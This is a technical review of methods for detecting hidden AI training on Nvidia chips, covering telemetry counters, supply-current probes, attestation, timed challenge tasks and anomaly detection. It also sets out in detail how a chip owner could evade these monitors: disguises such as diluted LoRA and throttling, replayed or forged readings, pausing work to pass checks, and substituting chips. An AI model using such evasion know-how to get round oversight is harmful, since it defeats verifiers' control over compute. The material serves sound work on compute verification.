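The paper's explanation is partly wrong, or at least incomplete. According to the paper, the detector recognises traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, as the chips exchange weights and gradients. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink. The PCIe counters measure the separate route between a chip and its host computer, and the paper lists NVLink throughput among the readings that a fuller monitor could add. The detector could therefore pick up the exchange only indirectly, such as through a drop in power or utilization while chips wait for data. With one reading a second, even these drops would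 often blur together.

The detection rates were high, but the disguises may have been weak. The detector trained only on undisguised work already caught 72% to 100% of them. The four families were also variations on two ideas, so each resembled others in the training set. The researchers tried white-box disguises only on single chips, where these did the most damage, so the results don't show how an owner with eight chips and a copy of the detector would have fared.

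The experiments also all took place within one machine, whereas a frontier run is several thousand times larger and connects thousands of machines through a slower network. Rahman and Tajdari expect the extra communication to keep training distinctive, which is plausible, but they have not tested it. They also wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI. An owner who rewrites the low-level programs that run on the chip might control its load more precisely.

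The test runs were also short. The first 30 seconds make up a tenth of a five-minute run but almost none of a three-month one, so the features that describe how memory fills would be available for very little of a long recording. But the verifier would also have far more data from a long run. If the 42.6% rate for diluted LoRA applies to individual windows, an hour of diluted LoRA would produce about 51 flagged windows out of 120, compared with four for ordinary inference at the average false-alarm rate.

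Better evidence would require recordings of large runs with reliable labels. The LessWrong essay *open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical* points out that frontier companies have the runs but probably won't share the labels, while individual researchers can label their runs but have few chips. It proposes collecting counter readings from public supercomputers that train open models, starting with Alps in Switzerland, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

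### False alarms across a fleet

In the pooled test, the detector flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. Each chip produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, so a company using 100,000 chips only to serve a chatbot would set off about 8.8 million false alarms a day.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common training is. In the test, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but training made up 62% of the runs. If training filled only 1% of a fleet's windows and both error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in four would be correct.

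A sensible verifier wouldn't act on an alarm from a single window. If false alarms occur at random, counting alarms over a few hours rules out nearly all of them, because no chip that isn't training would set off alarms in far more than 3% of windows for long. But false alarms may cluster in particular jobs that always resemble training. In the worst case, 3% of the fleet's work would set off alarms continuously, and counting for longer would not help. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that would be about 3,000 chips, nearly as many as a 90-day training run at the European threshold needs.

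The experiment can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because it didn't include data-processing pipelines or inference for many simultaneous users. Serving many users at once is the main work of a large AI company's inference fleet, and a single test program doesn't reproduce how that load rises and falls.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before the detector flags a window, but the detector will then miss more training. A detector retrained to flag training disguised as inference could also flag more real inference. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for its held-out tests, so a rise in detection from 52% to 87% could reflect either a more accurate detector or one that flags more windows of every kind.

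### More detailed counters

Nvidia's chips can report much more than the nine NVML counters. *Wave*, sept-usc's published code for a 2026 conference paper, uses Nsight Compute, Nvidia's performance analysis tool. The tool can count the arithmetic operations and the bytes loaded from memory for each kernel, a small program that the chip runs as one unit. The counts for the large matrix multiplications depend on the model's dimensions, so a verifier can use them to work out the model's size.

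WAVE uses this to check whether a cloud company is serving the model it claims. It searches for a smaller model that would fit the same counts. If one exists, the company could be running a cheaper model than customers paid for. The tests cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three kinds of Nvidia chip. WAVE can also check that a model is no larger than declared, and its tests include an attacker who splits layers into smaller multiplications to hide their size.

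WAVE doesn't detect training, so its accuracy isn't comparable with that of the NVML detector. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters, and that collecting them adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. At that rate, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Reading the NVML counters doesn't measurably slow the chip.

Spot checks would reduce the slowdown. If the extra time is the same for every kernel, measuring one kernel in a thousand would slow a job by only 1% to 5%. But according to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the profiling tool inserts its own libraries into the program it measures and intercepts that program's communication with the driver. An owner who controls the program could notice this and switch to permitted work until the check ended. By contrast, a verifier can read the simpler counters all the time.

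### The cryptomining precedent

Security researchers faced a similar problem with cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining repeats the same calculation, which gives it a steady signature. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) recorded 28 kinds of processor event on two laptops while they mined 11 currencies and while they ran 11 ordinary tasks, such as video calls and games. A random forest distinguished mining from the ordinary tasks almost perfectly, even with five-second samples. It also recognised mining software that was new to it, but a profile from one processor model didn't work on another.

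They did not test disguised mining. They reasoned that a miner who slowed down or ran extra calculations would lose income, and assumed that criminals would want to maximise profit. That assumption is reasonable for someone who only wants to earn money from stolen computing time, but weaker for an owner who wants a trained model, because the model may be worth far more than it costs to hide the training.

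Nvidia later tried to detect mining on chips that the miners owned. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes how the RTX 3060 graphics card used hardware, firmware and driver changes to detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed. Nvidia then accidentally removed the limit in a driver for developers. The limiter also missed some other currencies, and Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reports that a tester mined them at a profit.

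Miners eventually defeated the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that one program restored 70% of normal Ethereum mining speed, and another later reached 100% on the RTX 3080 Ti. Unlike the criminals Gangwal and colleagues considered, these miners owned the cards, so they could keep trying changes and see immediately from the mining speed whether each one had triggered the limiter. A chip owner with a copy of a training detector could test disguises in the same way, without risking an accusation before finding one that worked.

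## When chip readings can be forged or incomplete

An owner who can forge a chip's readings doesn't need to disguise the training. The training can run at full speed, without the slowdown from padding, throttling or interleaving, while the verifier receives readings that describe other work. The same is true of a cloud provider that helps a customer cheat.

### Invented and replayed readings

Invented readings have to be consistent with each other. On a real chip, for example, temperature follows power with a short delay, and a verifier can check for such relationships. A replayed recording of permitted work passes these checks because the relationships in it are genuine. Hardening the classifier doesn't help against replays, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of permitted work will flag about 3% of replays, whatever the chip is really doing.

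The verifier could search its archive for exact repeats, but the owner can avoid them by making new recordings on chips that are doing permitted work. A better check is to compare the readings with measurements the owner's software doesn't produce, such as those from a trusted electricity meter.

### From the sensor to the verifier

Yang, Adámek and Armour took several Nvidia cards apart to find out how they measure power (*Part-time Power Measurements*, 2023). The supply current flows through small resistors on the circuit board, and a monitoring chip calculates the current from the voltage across them. The result then passes through several layers of software before it reaches a verifier.

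| Stage | What happens | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Resistors and a monitoring chip measure the current | Nobody has altered the circuit |
| Firmware | Software built into the card turns measurements into counter values | The firmware is Nvidia's own |
| Driver | The host computer's driver requests the values and passes them to NVML | The owner hasn't changed the driver or put other software in between |
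| Monitoring program | A program collects the readings and sends them out | The program is the approved one and is reading the right chip |
| Verifier | The verifier stores and classifies the readings | They are recent, unaltered and from the chip named in them |

Tampering at any stage is enough to falsify the reading, because the later stages pass on whatever they receive. Even the sensor is vulnerable. Yang and colleagues mention overclocking enthusiasts who modified the resistors so their cards would exceed the normal power limit. No software protection can prevent that, but an owner would have to alter thousands of boards by hand, and an inspector could open a few to check for changes.

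### Three protections

Rahman and Tajdari say in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that their results hold only if the chips have three protections.

The first is a tamper-resistant read path, which gives the monitoring program counter values from a source the owner can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the chip's firmware. Without it, software with enough privileges can return false values.

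The second is signed, fresh readings. The chip signs each message with a key built into the hardware, so nobody can change the message on the way. To prevent replays, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, which the chip has to include in the signed message. An old recording can't contain a number the verifier has just chosen. But a signature protects a reading only once it is signed. If the driver has already falsified the value, the signature will still be valid, so the chip has to sign the reading close to the sensor.

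The third is verified monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari want proof that the owner hasn't replaced the monitoring program or the classifier, for example with a version that labels everything as inference. The raw readings are small enough to send, so the verifier could run the classifier on its own computers. Then only the program that collects the readings would need checking.

### What current chips can prove

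Nvidia's chips already have some of the necessary technology. They support attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running so that someone elsewhere can check it. Nvidia introduced attestation for its graphics chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine.

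*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how attestation works on the H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. At startup, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it. On request, the chip produces a report of 64 records, each containing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It signs the report with a key derived from its built-in identity. The verifier traces that signature back to Nvidia and compares the hashes with Nvidia's published values.

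NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what this check can establish, including the chip's identity and model, its firmware version, whether the nonce matches, and whether secure boot and debugging are switched on. Power, utilization and the other counters aren't on the list, so the check can prove which firmware a chip is running but not how much power it has used. Since the chip already has a signing key and handles nonces, signed counter readings would probably need new firmware rather than a new chip. Only NVIDIA could supply that firmware, because the chip rejects firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed.

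The check also skips the driver, which every NVML reading passes through. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports loading a modified driver module and still passing attestation. A reply explains that the chip's report covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, but not the driver itself.

The host computer's main processor checks the driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The processor signs a measurement of the software loaded into a protected virtual machine, the graphics chip signs its own report, and the two communicate over an encrypted link. Intel recommends attesting both, because trust in the graphics chip depends on the processor's protected environment. A verifier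 could require owners to run an approved driver and monitoring program inside such a virtual machine, which would provide much of the third protection and part of the first.

The signed measurement used in confidential computing covers the software only at launch, so it would not show later changes. Confidential computing also assumes that a virtual machine's users want to protect it, but here the chip owner controls both the host and the work inside. A training job with administrator rights could interfere with a monitoring program running beside it.

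Gu and colleagues also found a weakness in the channel between the driver and the chip's management firmware. The commands are encrypted, but some of the surrounding data isn't, which could let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers did not test whether this affects counter readings. The design also doesn't guarantee that readings stay available, so an owner can always cut them off. The rules would therefore have to treat long gaps as suspicious.

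Physical attacks are probably the most serious problem, since the owner has the machines. Monfared and colleagues cite repeated breaks of protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, and TEE.fail, a low-cost attack from 2025 that tapped a server's memory bus. They conclude that Nvidia's confidential computing isn't enough against a well-resourced attacker.

### Nvidia's telemetry service

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects readings from whole fleets of chips. Converge Digest (2026) reported in May that it had become generally available, free to owners of Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An agent program on each host computer sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the owner can view them. According to Nvidia, the service covers NVLink and networking as well as the chips, so it collects some of the evidence of communication that the nine-counter detector lacked. It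 also runs attestation daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

The service is meant to help owners find faults and idle capacity. NVIDIA describes it as optional, and it relies on owners' cooperation. Its agent runs on the owner's host and reads the counters through NVML and a related NVIDIA tool, DCGM. NVIDIA's *Architecture* lists sending the data elsewhere as an optional step. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the service's attestation applies to systems outside confidential-computing mode, so it doesn't include the processor's check on the driver.

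The chip's signature covers the evidence about its firmware and configuration, but Nvidia describes no such signature on the counter readings. A chip owner could therefore replay recorded readings alongside a genuine attestation. As of December 2026, the second protection exists for firmware reports but not for the readings a training detector needs. Monitoring does look manageable in practice, since Nvidia developed the service from its experience running hundreds of thousands of its own chips. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, which a verifier could inspect and adapt.

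### What genuine readings leave out

Readings that haven't been forged can still have gaps. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 Nvidia cards with a program that switched between high and low power at controlled intervals, and checked some of the cards against an external meter. On the A100, the power reading changed about every 100 milliseconds, but each value covered only 25 milliseconds, so the card didn't measure its power 75% of the time. The H100 has the same gap when it reports "instant" power, while its default reading is an average over one second. *PowerSensor3* (2025) also gives a refresh rate of about ten times a second for Nvidia chips, which is slower than the general rate for the counters.

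A monitor that reads an A100 once a second measures only 25 milliseconds of each second, or 2.5%. On an H100 with default settings, the reading covers the whole second but smooths out shorter changes, including most individual training steps.

These gaps can produce large errors over short periods. In one test, an A100 ran the same small program four times in a third of a second, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Longer recordings help if the timing of the work drifts relative to the sampling, because the sensor then catches different parts of the work. An owner might try to put the heaviest work in the gaps, but Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to control when sampling starts or to synchronise with it. An owner who modifies the card might be able to do so.

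The sensor itself was usually accurate to within about 5%, or 35 watts at a 700-watt draw, whereas Nvidia specified 5 watts. The error varied from card to card but was very consistent on any one card, so a verifier can trust a change in one chip's power more than a small difference between two chips. The error matters little for detection based on the shape of the power curve, but more for adding up energy. The study dates from 2023 and doesn't cover Blackwell.

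Many Nvidia chips also have a counter for total energy used. This would help a verifier because the total includes energy used between readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter as its main measure of energy because one-second power averages miss short events.

Researchers disagree about the counter's accuracy. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls it exact for the purpose, but notes that workstation and consumer cards lack one. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) calls naive use unreliable because the underlying sensor samples only about 25% of the runtime, and cites Yang and colleagues for corrections averaging 35% and reaching 65%. But Yang and colleagues calculated energy from a series of power readings, not from this counter, so their figures show that the sensor can mislead but not how far off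 the counter is. A verifier should test the counter against an external meter before using it to account for compute.

Utilization is the easiest counter to misread. Nvidia defines it as the percentage of a recent period during which at least one program was running on the chip. A small program on one of the H100's 132 processing units can push it to 100%, as can a frontier training run. It differs from U in the European Commission's formula, which is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves. A run with U at 34% can show utilization close to 100%, so a verifier who confused the two would overestimate the compute almost threefold. Similarly, memory utilization is the share of time the chip spent reading or writing memory, not how full the memory was.

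### Timed tasks instead of counters

Monfared and colleagues avoid the built-in counters. In their design, the verifier sends the chip a task, then checks the answer and how long it took. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late. Each task includes fresh random data, so the owner can't reuse old answers. The researchers tried four kinds of task on two Nvidia chips, the older T4 and the H100.

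| Task | What it mainly occupies | Chip | Effect of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for an input whose hash falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | Slower beside a model with 1.1 billion weights, and slower still beside one with 7 billion |
| Long chains of squaring, where each step needs the previous result | General-purpose cores | T4 | Slower, by an amount that depends on which cores the model uses |
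| Multiplying large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | H100 | Slower, with longer delays for larger models |
| Hashing data stored in the chip's memory | Memory | H100 | More than 350 milliseconds slower if the data has moved to the host computer |

For the first three tasks, the verifier repeats the test and calculates the average time per round, T. It accepts that the chip is available if

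T ≤ 1 / λ

where λ is the lowest acceptable rate of completed rounds.

The hash search needs many rounds because the time to find an answer depends partly on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n rounds has a relative error of about 1/√n. It takes about 400 rounds to distinguish a 10% slowdown from chance at two standard errors. The squaring chains give much steadier times because the number of steps is fixed.

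In the memory test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory with random data, then sends challenges at random moments, up to two minutes apart. To answer, the chip has to read from scattered places in that data. If the owner has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the chip must fetch it over the much slower PCIe link. In 550 runs, data held on the chip was easy to tell apart from data moved to the host. A model with 72 billion weights didn't fit beside the test data, so some of the data spilled into the host's memory and the answers came late.

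The first three tasks run continuously, which raises power use and slows any legitimate work on the chip. The memory test adds almost nothing to power use and barely slows inference, but it takes up three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100. An owner serving large models to customers couldn't spare that much. The test is better suited to chips the owner has declared idle, where it could help a verifier reduce unexplained chip-hours, though it can still miss work that fits in the remaining 20 gigabytes.

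The four tasks show whether a chip is busy, but not whether it is training a model, and the competing work in the experiments was always inference. Monfared and colleagues also set no formal thresholds and report no detection or false-alarm rates, so their results can't be compared with those of the counter-based detector.

The main objection is that the tasks run on hardware the owner controls. If computing tasks arrive only occasionally, the owner could pause the hidden work, answer on time and then resume. Running the tasks continuously prevents this but takes up the chip's computing capacity. Pausing helps less against the memory test, because copying 60 gigabytes back over the PCIe link takes about a second, well over the 350-millisecond gap that the verifier can detect.

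The owner could also have a different chip respond in place of the monitored one. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in the chip's arithmetic, which vary between chip models. It would expose a substitute of a different model but not one of the same model, a limitation they accept. They describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proofs, and do not claim that the measurements fully resist an adversary.

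A verifier can limit substitution by giving every declared chip different data and testing them all at once. A spare H100 can hold only one 60-gigabyte set, so the owner would need one free chip for each chip under test. But an owner with hidden H100s could use them to answer while the declared chips train, so the method also depends on the verifier having a complete inventory of the owner's chips.

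## Recognising disguised training from a chip's supply current

Forged counter readings don't affect a sensor on the chip's power cable, so an owner trying to evade it has to change the computation itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tested how well such a sensor recognises training, with and without attempts to disguise it.

### What the coil senses

Their sensor was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of spirally wound wire that closes around a cable without touching the metal inside. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field around it. When the current changes, the field changes too, and this induces a voltage in the coil:

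V = M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes, and M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape and number of turns. A small circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the current.

A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so the coil can't detect it. The coil used in the experiment responds to changes at frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz. A chip drawing a constant 50 amps would produce the same reading as one that was switched off. The coil therefore can't measure power or energy, or help a verifier count FLOP. But a working chip's current fluctuates all the time in a pattern that depends on the work, so the coil helps a verifier classify that work.

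### The quiet part of a training step

Training stands out mainly through its optimizer update, which memory speed limits.

In *FORGE*, Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026) count roughly a dozen arithmetic operations per weight in an update. The chip also moves 16 bytes per weight, because it reads and writes the weight, its gradient and two running averages, each two bytes long. They measured a top memory speed of 4,252 gigabytes per second on an H200, and a standard version of the update reached 61% of that speed.

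For a model with 14 billion weights, the update moves 224 gigabytes, which takes about 86 milliseconds at that speed. The arithmetic alone would take less than 3 milliseconds at 60 trillion 32-bit operations per second, the peak NVIDIA lists for the card Gargiulo and Kulp used. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for most of the update while data is moved. They are busy during the forward and backward passes, which perform about 25,000 operations per weight with the batches of about 4,000 tokens used in most of the training recordings.

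While the arithmetic units wait, the current fluctuates much less, and this drop in fluctuation is the "dip" that marks an update. The average current probably falls too, but a change lasting 86 milliseconds is mostly too slow for the coil to register.

One training cycle of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, took 1.24 seconds with two batches per update, so the update would take up about 7% of the cycle. The probe takes more than 800,000 samples during each update.

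### Ordinary workloads

Gargiulo and Kulp first made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. They ran four tasks on each of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation (processing several batches before each update). Another 25 workloads were unrelated to AI, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and idling. The researchers recorded each model-task pair and each non-AI workload ten times, reloading the model every time so that traces of earlier work couldn't help the detector.

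Like the counter-based detector, the supply-current detector uses two random forests in turn. Of its 30 features, 22 describe how the signal divides among fast and slow fluctuations, and 8 describe how its strength varies over time. None depends on the signal's overall strength, so an owner can't escape detection just by making every fluctuation smaller.

The detector correctly classified 97% of recordings of models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training". The inference recordings contained only prompt reading, with the same batch size as training. This made the test harder in one respect, because the detector couldn't rely on differences in batch size or on the distinctive pattern of token generation. But the detector was neither trained nor tested on token generation, which is a large part of what a chatbot's chips do.

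A much slower sensor would work nearly as well. Almost all of the signal's power lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256. At two bytes per sample, this reduces the data from 1.7 terabytes per chip per day to 6.6 gigabytes. For 100,000 chips, that is still about 660 terabytes a day, some 2,000 times as much as the counter readings. A verifier would probably calculate the features on site and discard the raw samples, which would make it harder to recheck old recordings for newly discovered disguises.

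### Four disguises

The researchers then made 170 recordings of each of four disguises, ten per model, all meant to pass training off as inference.

One disguise breaks the optimizer update into smaller portions with inference in between. This shortens each quiet stretch in the supply current, but the chip still has to move all the data. The other disguises are throttling, diluting training with decoy inference, and diluted LoRA, which mixes decoy inference with LoRA steps instead of full training steps and so has a much smaller update to hide.

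The table gives detection rates for three versions of the detector. The first learned only from ordinary work. The two hardened versions also learned from examples of disguised training, but one version's examples left out the disguise being tested and the other's left out the models being tested.

| Training | Ordinary examples only | Hardened, disguise held out | Hardened, models held out |
|---|---|---|---|
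| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Update broken up | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttled | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Diluted with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with a separate test for the dip | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals. To calculate one, a researcher draws seventeen models at random from the seventeen tested, allowing repeats, averages their detection rates, and does this many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of those averages. The 48–88% range is therefore for the average detection rate, and the rate for a particular model could be well outside it. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of models, but not from the choice of chip or disguise. Even a 100% detection rate, with all 170 recordings caught, is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly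 2%.

The held-out test of diluted LoRA should have been fairly easy, because the detector's examples included undisguised LoRA and diluted full training, often on the same models. The detector still missed a large share of the diluted LoRA. It did much better when its examples included diluted LoRA on other models. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that an unfamiliar disguise is a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model, and the table supports this.

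They give throughput penalties for four of the seventeen models, ranging from 28.1% to 69.3% relative to undisguised full fine-tuning, or about 1.4 to 3.3 times the chip-time. Breaking up the update reduced throughput by at least 28% and hid nothing. Diluted LoRA had the largest penalty of any disguise on the three smaller models, at 61.9% to 69.3%, but its penalty was only 33.8% on the largest, GPT-OSS 20B. These figures understate the loss for an owner who wanted to use LoRA anyway, because the baseline is full fine-tuning, which is slower.

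The counters in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* caught 42.6% of diluted LoRA in the hardest held-out test, slightly below the probe's range of detection rates. Gargiulo and Kulp think the faster sensor makes evasion substantially harder, which is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards the probe because the 42.6% comes from a white-box attack, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp didn't tune their disguises against their own detector.

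### Finding a single update

In diluted LoRA, the update fills only about 1% of the recording, while the detector's features describe the whole of it. Suppose a measurement has the value a during inference and b during the update. Its average over the recording is then

0.99 × a + 0.01 × b

Even if b is only half of a, the average falls by just 0.5%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

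Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a test that looks for the update directly. It divides the recording into about 10,000 frames of half a millisecond and calculates how strongly the current fluctuates in each. It then averages these values over every 20-millisecond stretch and compares the quietest stretch with the typical level:

depth = 1 − (quietest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording)

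The current fluctuates with fairly even strength during forward and backward passes, so they give a depth near 0. Diluted LoRA typically gave a depth of about 0.68, meaning that at the quietest point the current fluctuated about a third as strongly as usual.

An idle moment also produces a deep dip, so the test checks which frequencies remain during the dip. During an update, most of the remaining fluctuation is slow, below 10,000 cycles a second, while on an idle chip it is mostly fast electrical noise. If the forest has labelled a recording as inference but the test finds a deep dip with mostly slow fluctuation, the detector changes the label to training.

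This test raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98% for the hardened detector, and to 90–100% for the one trained without disguised examples. More decoy inference doesn't help the owner much, because the test depends on the quietest moment rather than the average. The owner would have to change the training update itself or make updates so rare that most recordings don't include one.

The 98% is still weaker evidence than a true held-out result. The researchers set the threshold using only ordinary recordings, but they designed the test specifically to catch diluted LoRA, and nobody then tried to evade it. The test also applies only to recordings that the first forest has already classified as AI work. The probe has not been tested on training that imitates non-AI work, as some disguises in the counter study did.

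### From one card to a cluster

All 1,610 recordings, about two and a quarter hours in total, came from a single H200 NVL. This version of the chip is a card that plugs into a server slot and takes most of its power through a cable. Kimpson, who used the same kind of card, notes that a clamp on the cable misses the current that enters through the slot. The SXM version, which is more common in large training clusters, is a module powered through the board beneath it. It has no cable of its own to clamp, so a verifier would need a different sensor, probably one built into the board.

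Large runs can also shorten each chip's update, because many systems divide the weights and running averages among the chips, and each chip updates only its share. If 1,000 chips share a model with a trillion weights, each updates a billion, which takes about 6 milliseconds at the speed calculated above. The dip test averages over 20 milliseconds, so it could miss a dip that short. But chips in a cluster also pause to exchange gradients, and those pauses might make training easier to recognise.

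Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. Their detection rates don't apply to recordings without one, which would contain only forward and backward passes. Large runs can go more than five seconds between updates, so some recordings would miss them. Continuous monitoring largely solves this. A 90-day run that updates its weights every ten seconds makes nearly 780,000 updates, and the verifier needs to recognise only some of them, provided false alarms are much rarer.

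New training software could weaken the signature even if nobody intended to hide training. Most software schedules the update as a separate phase, but a method that Kukreja and colleagues developed to save memory performs each part of the update during the backward pass, as soon as the gradient is ready. When several copies of a model train together, the update still has to wait for the copies to combine their gradients, so part of the separate phase would remain. A verifier would need new recordings whenever common training software changed this much.

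Access may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that real agreements will rarely allow sensors this close to the chip. A verifier might need to fit probes to only a few chips. If 29,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips are secretly training, the chance that 20 chips picked at random include none of them is about 0.1%. This works only if the owner doesn't know which chips have working probes. Otherwise, the owner could keep the training off those chips.

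### Permitted work that looks like an update

The dip test caused no false alarms on the ordinary recordings only because Gargiulo and Kulp chose the lowest threshold that would cause none. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the dip test raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the detector trained on ordinary work and by 2.5 points for the hardened detector that had not been trained on the disguise. One chip produces 17,280 five-second recordings a day, so 2.5 points would mean about 430 extra false alarms daily.

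Real inference could cause more false alarms. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) measured an H100 and found that memory operations draw much less power than computation, so a chatbot's chips probably have stretches of lower power draw while they generate tokens. Some of those stretches might resemble an optimizer update, and the recordings used to set the threshold contained none of them.

Kimpson's results suggest that prompt reading can also be mistaken for training. He rebuilt the forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, without the dip test, and applied them to new recordings of a model with 168 million weights. The forest trained on ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prompt reading as training, but completely missed one of three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. The hardened forest caught all three runs, but also flagged every window of prompt reading. Neither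 forest flagged any token generation.

A likely reason is that the disguised examples consist largely of decoy prompt reading labelled as training, so the hardened forest may have learned to treat prompt reading itself as a sign of training. The rebuilt detector isn't an exact copy, as it scored 91% on the original recordings instead of 97%, and the new recordings used a different sampling rate and less filtering. But a verifier moving a detector from its own laboratory to an owner's chips would face similar differences, and Kimpson points out that the verifier could not have told from either forest which way it would fail.

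## Checking current against the work the owner declares

A verifier who knows what work a chip's owner has declared can check whether the chip's readings look like that work. This test is narrower than the detectors covered so far, which check whether readings look like training and which an owner can escape by making training look like almost anything else. Throttling or padding might make training harder to recognise, but under the narrower test that helps only if the result also resembles the declared job.

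Scher and Thiergart proposed this check because they expected owners to fool general classifiers easily. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's peak speed and inference uses 20%, so an owner could match inference's average by training at half speed. The verifier would also have built its classifier using its own chips, models and software, which may differ from the owner's.

Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the owner's code. The inspectors confirm that a chip is running, say, inference on a certain model, and record measurements as it runs. Afterwards they need only new measurements, and they look at the code again if these drift from the recording or the owner introduces a new kind of work. Scher and Thiergart expect the recording to depend little on what users ask the model, so the owner could use harmless prompts during the inspection and keep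 sensitive ones private.

Baker and colleagues describe a version for compute accounting, in which the verifier counts the chip-hours whose measurements match declared work. The verifier would make the recordings on its own similar hardware, although backdoored hardware could defeat this. They also note that an owner might cheat by finishing a declared job in fewer chip-hours than the verifier expects, while preserving the job's pattern, and using the saved hours for something else.

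Scher and Thiergart left several questions to experiments. They did not know which measurement to use, how steady a job's pattern stays over time, how finely to define a job, or whether the patterns are specific enough to tell jobs apart. They were also unsure how often inspectors could investigate alarms, how to protect the owner's secrets, and how inspectors could know that the code they read was the code running on the chip. Researchers had previously identified jobs on supercomputers from their power draw, but the users of those machines weren't trying to disguise their jobs.

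### A test on one chip

In November 2026, Kimpson published a test of this check using 23.4 hours of supply current recordings from one H200. Every AI job used the same 168-million-weight language model. The declared work was generating tokens, reading prompts and idling.

Two of the five disguises mixed training with inference. One alternated between the two, and the other ran them at the same time as separate programs, with training using the spare capacity. The remaining three disguises were varying the timing of training steps, padding the training, and capping the chip's power.

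Kimpson cut the current into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, adapted from those that Gargiulo and Kulp used. An isolation forest then scored how unusual each window was. Each of its 500 trees splits a sample of permitted windows at random, over and over, to separate them from one another. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits. The score is

s = 2^(−d/c)

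where d is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the average for a sample of that size. Fewer splits give a higher score.

Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of permitted work, none of which contained AI training. Another 340 windows, from a different day, were half token generation and half idling, and Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded. Together, the two sets form the reference, which is only 85 minutes long. The monitor starts an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, so that one odd window can't trigger it.

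The check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of training windows under each of the other disguises. A classifier did nearly as well, but it needed labelled examples of training from the same chip.

Kimpson also ran the check continuously over a day of recordings not used to fit the forest. They contained 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternating with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, which is about as fast as the alarm rule allows, because the windows overlap and start one second apart. The day included no training running alongside inference, so the evidence about detecting that disguise comes only from separate windows.

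### False alarms and a narrow margin

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only 28 minutes generating tokens and none reading prompts. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, though with so little data, the true rate during token generation could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour.

Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. A frontier run would still stand out because it would keep thousands of chips in alarm for weeks, but small fine-tuning jobs would be harder to separate from the noise.

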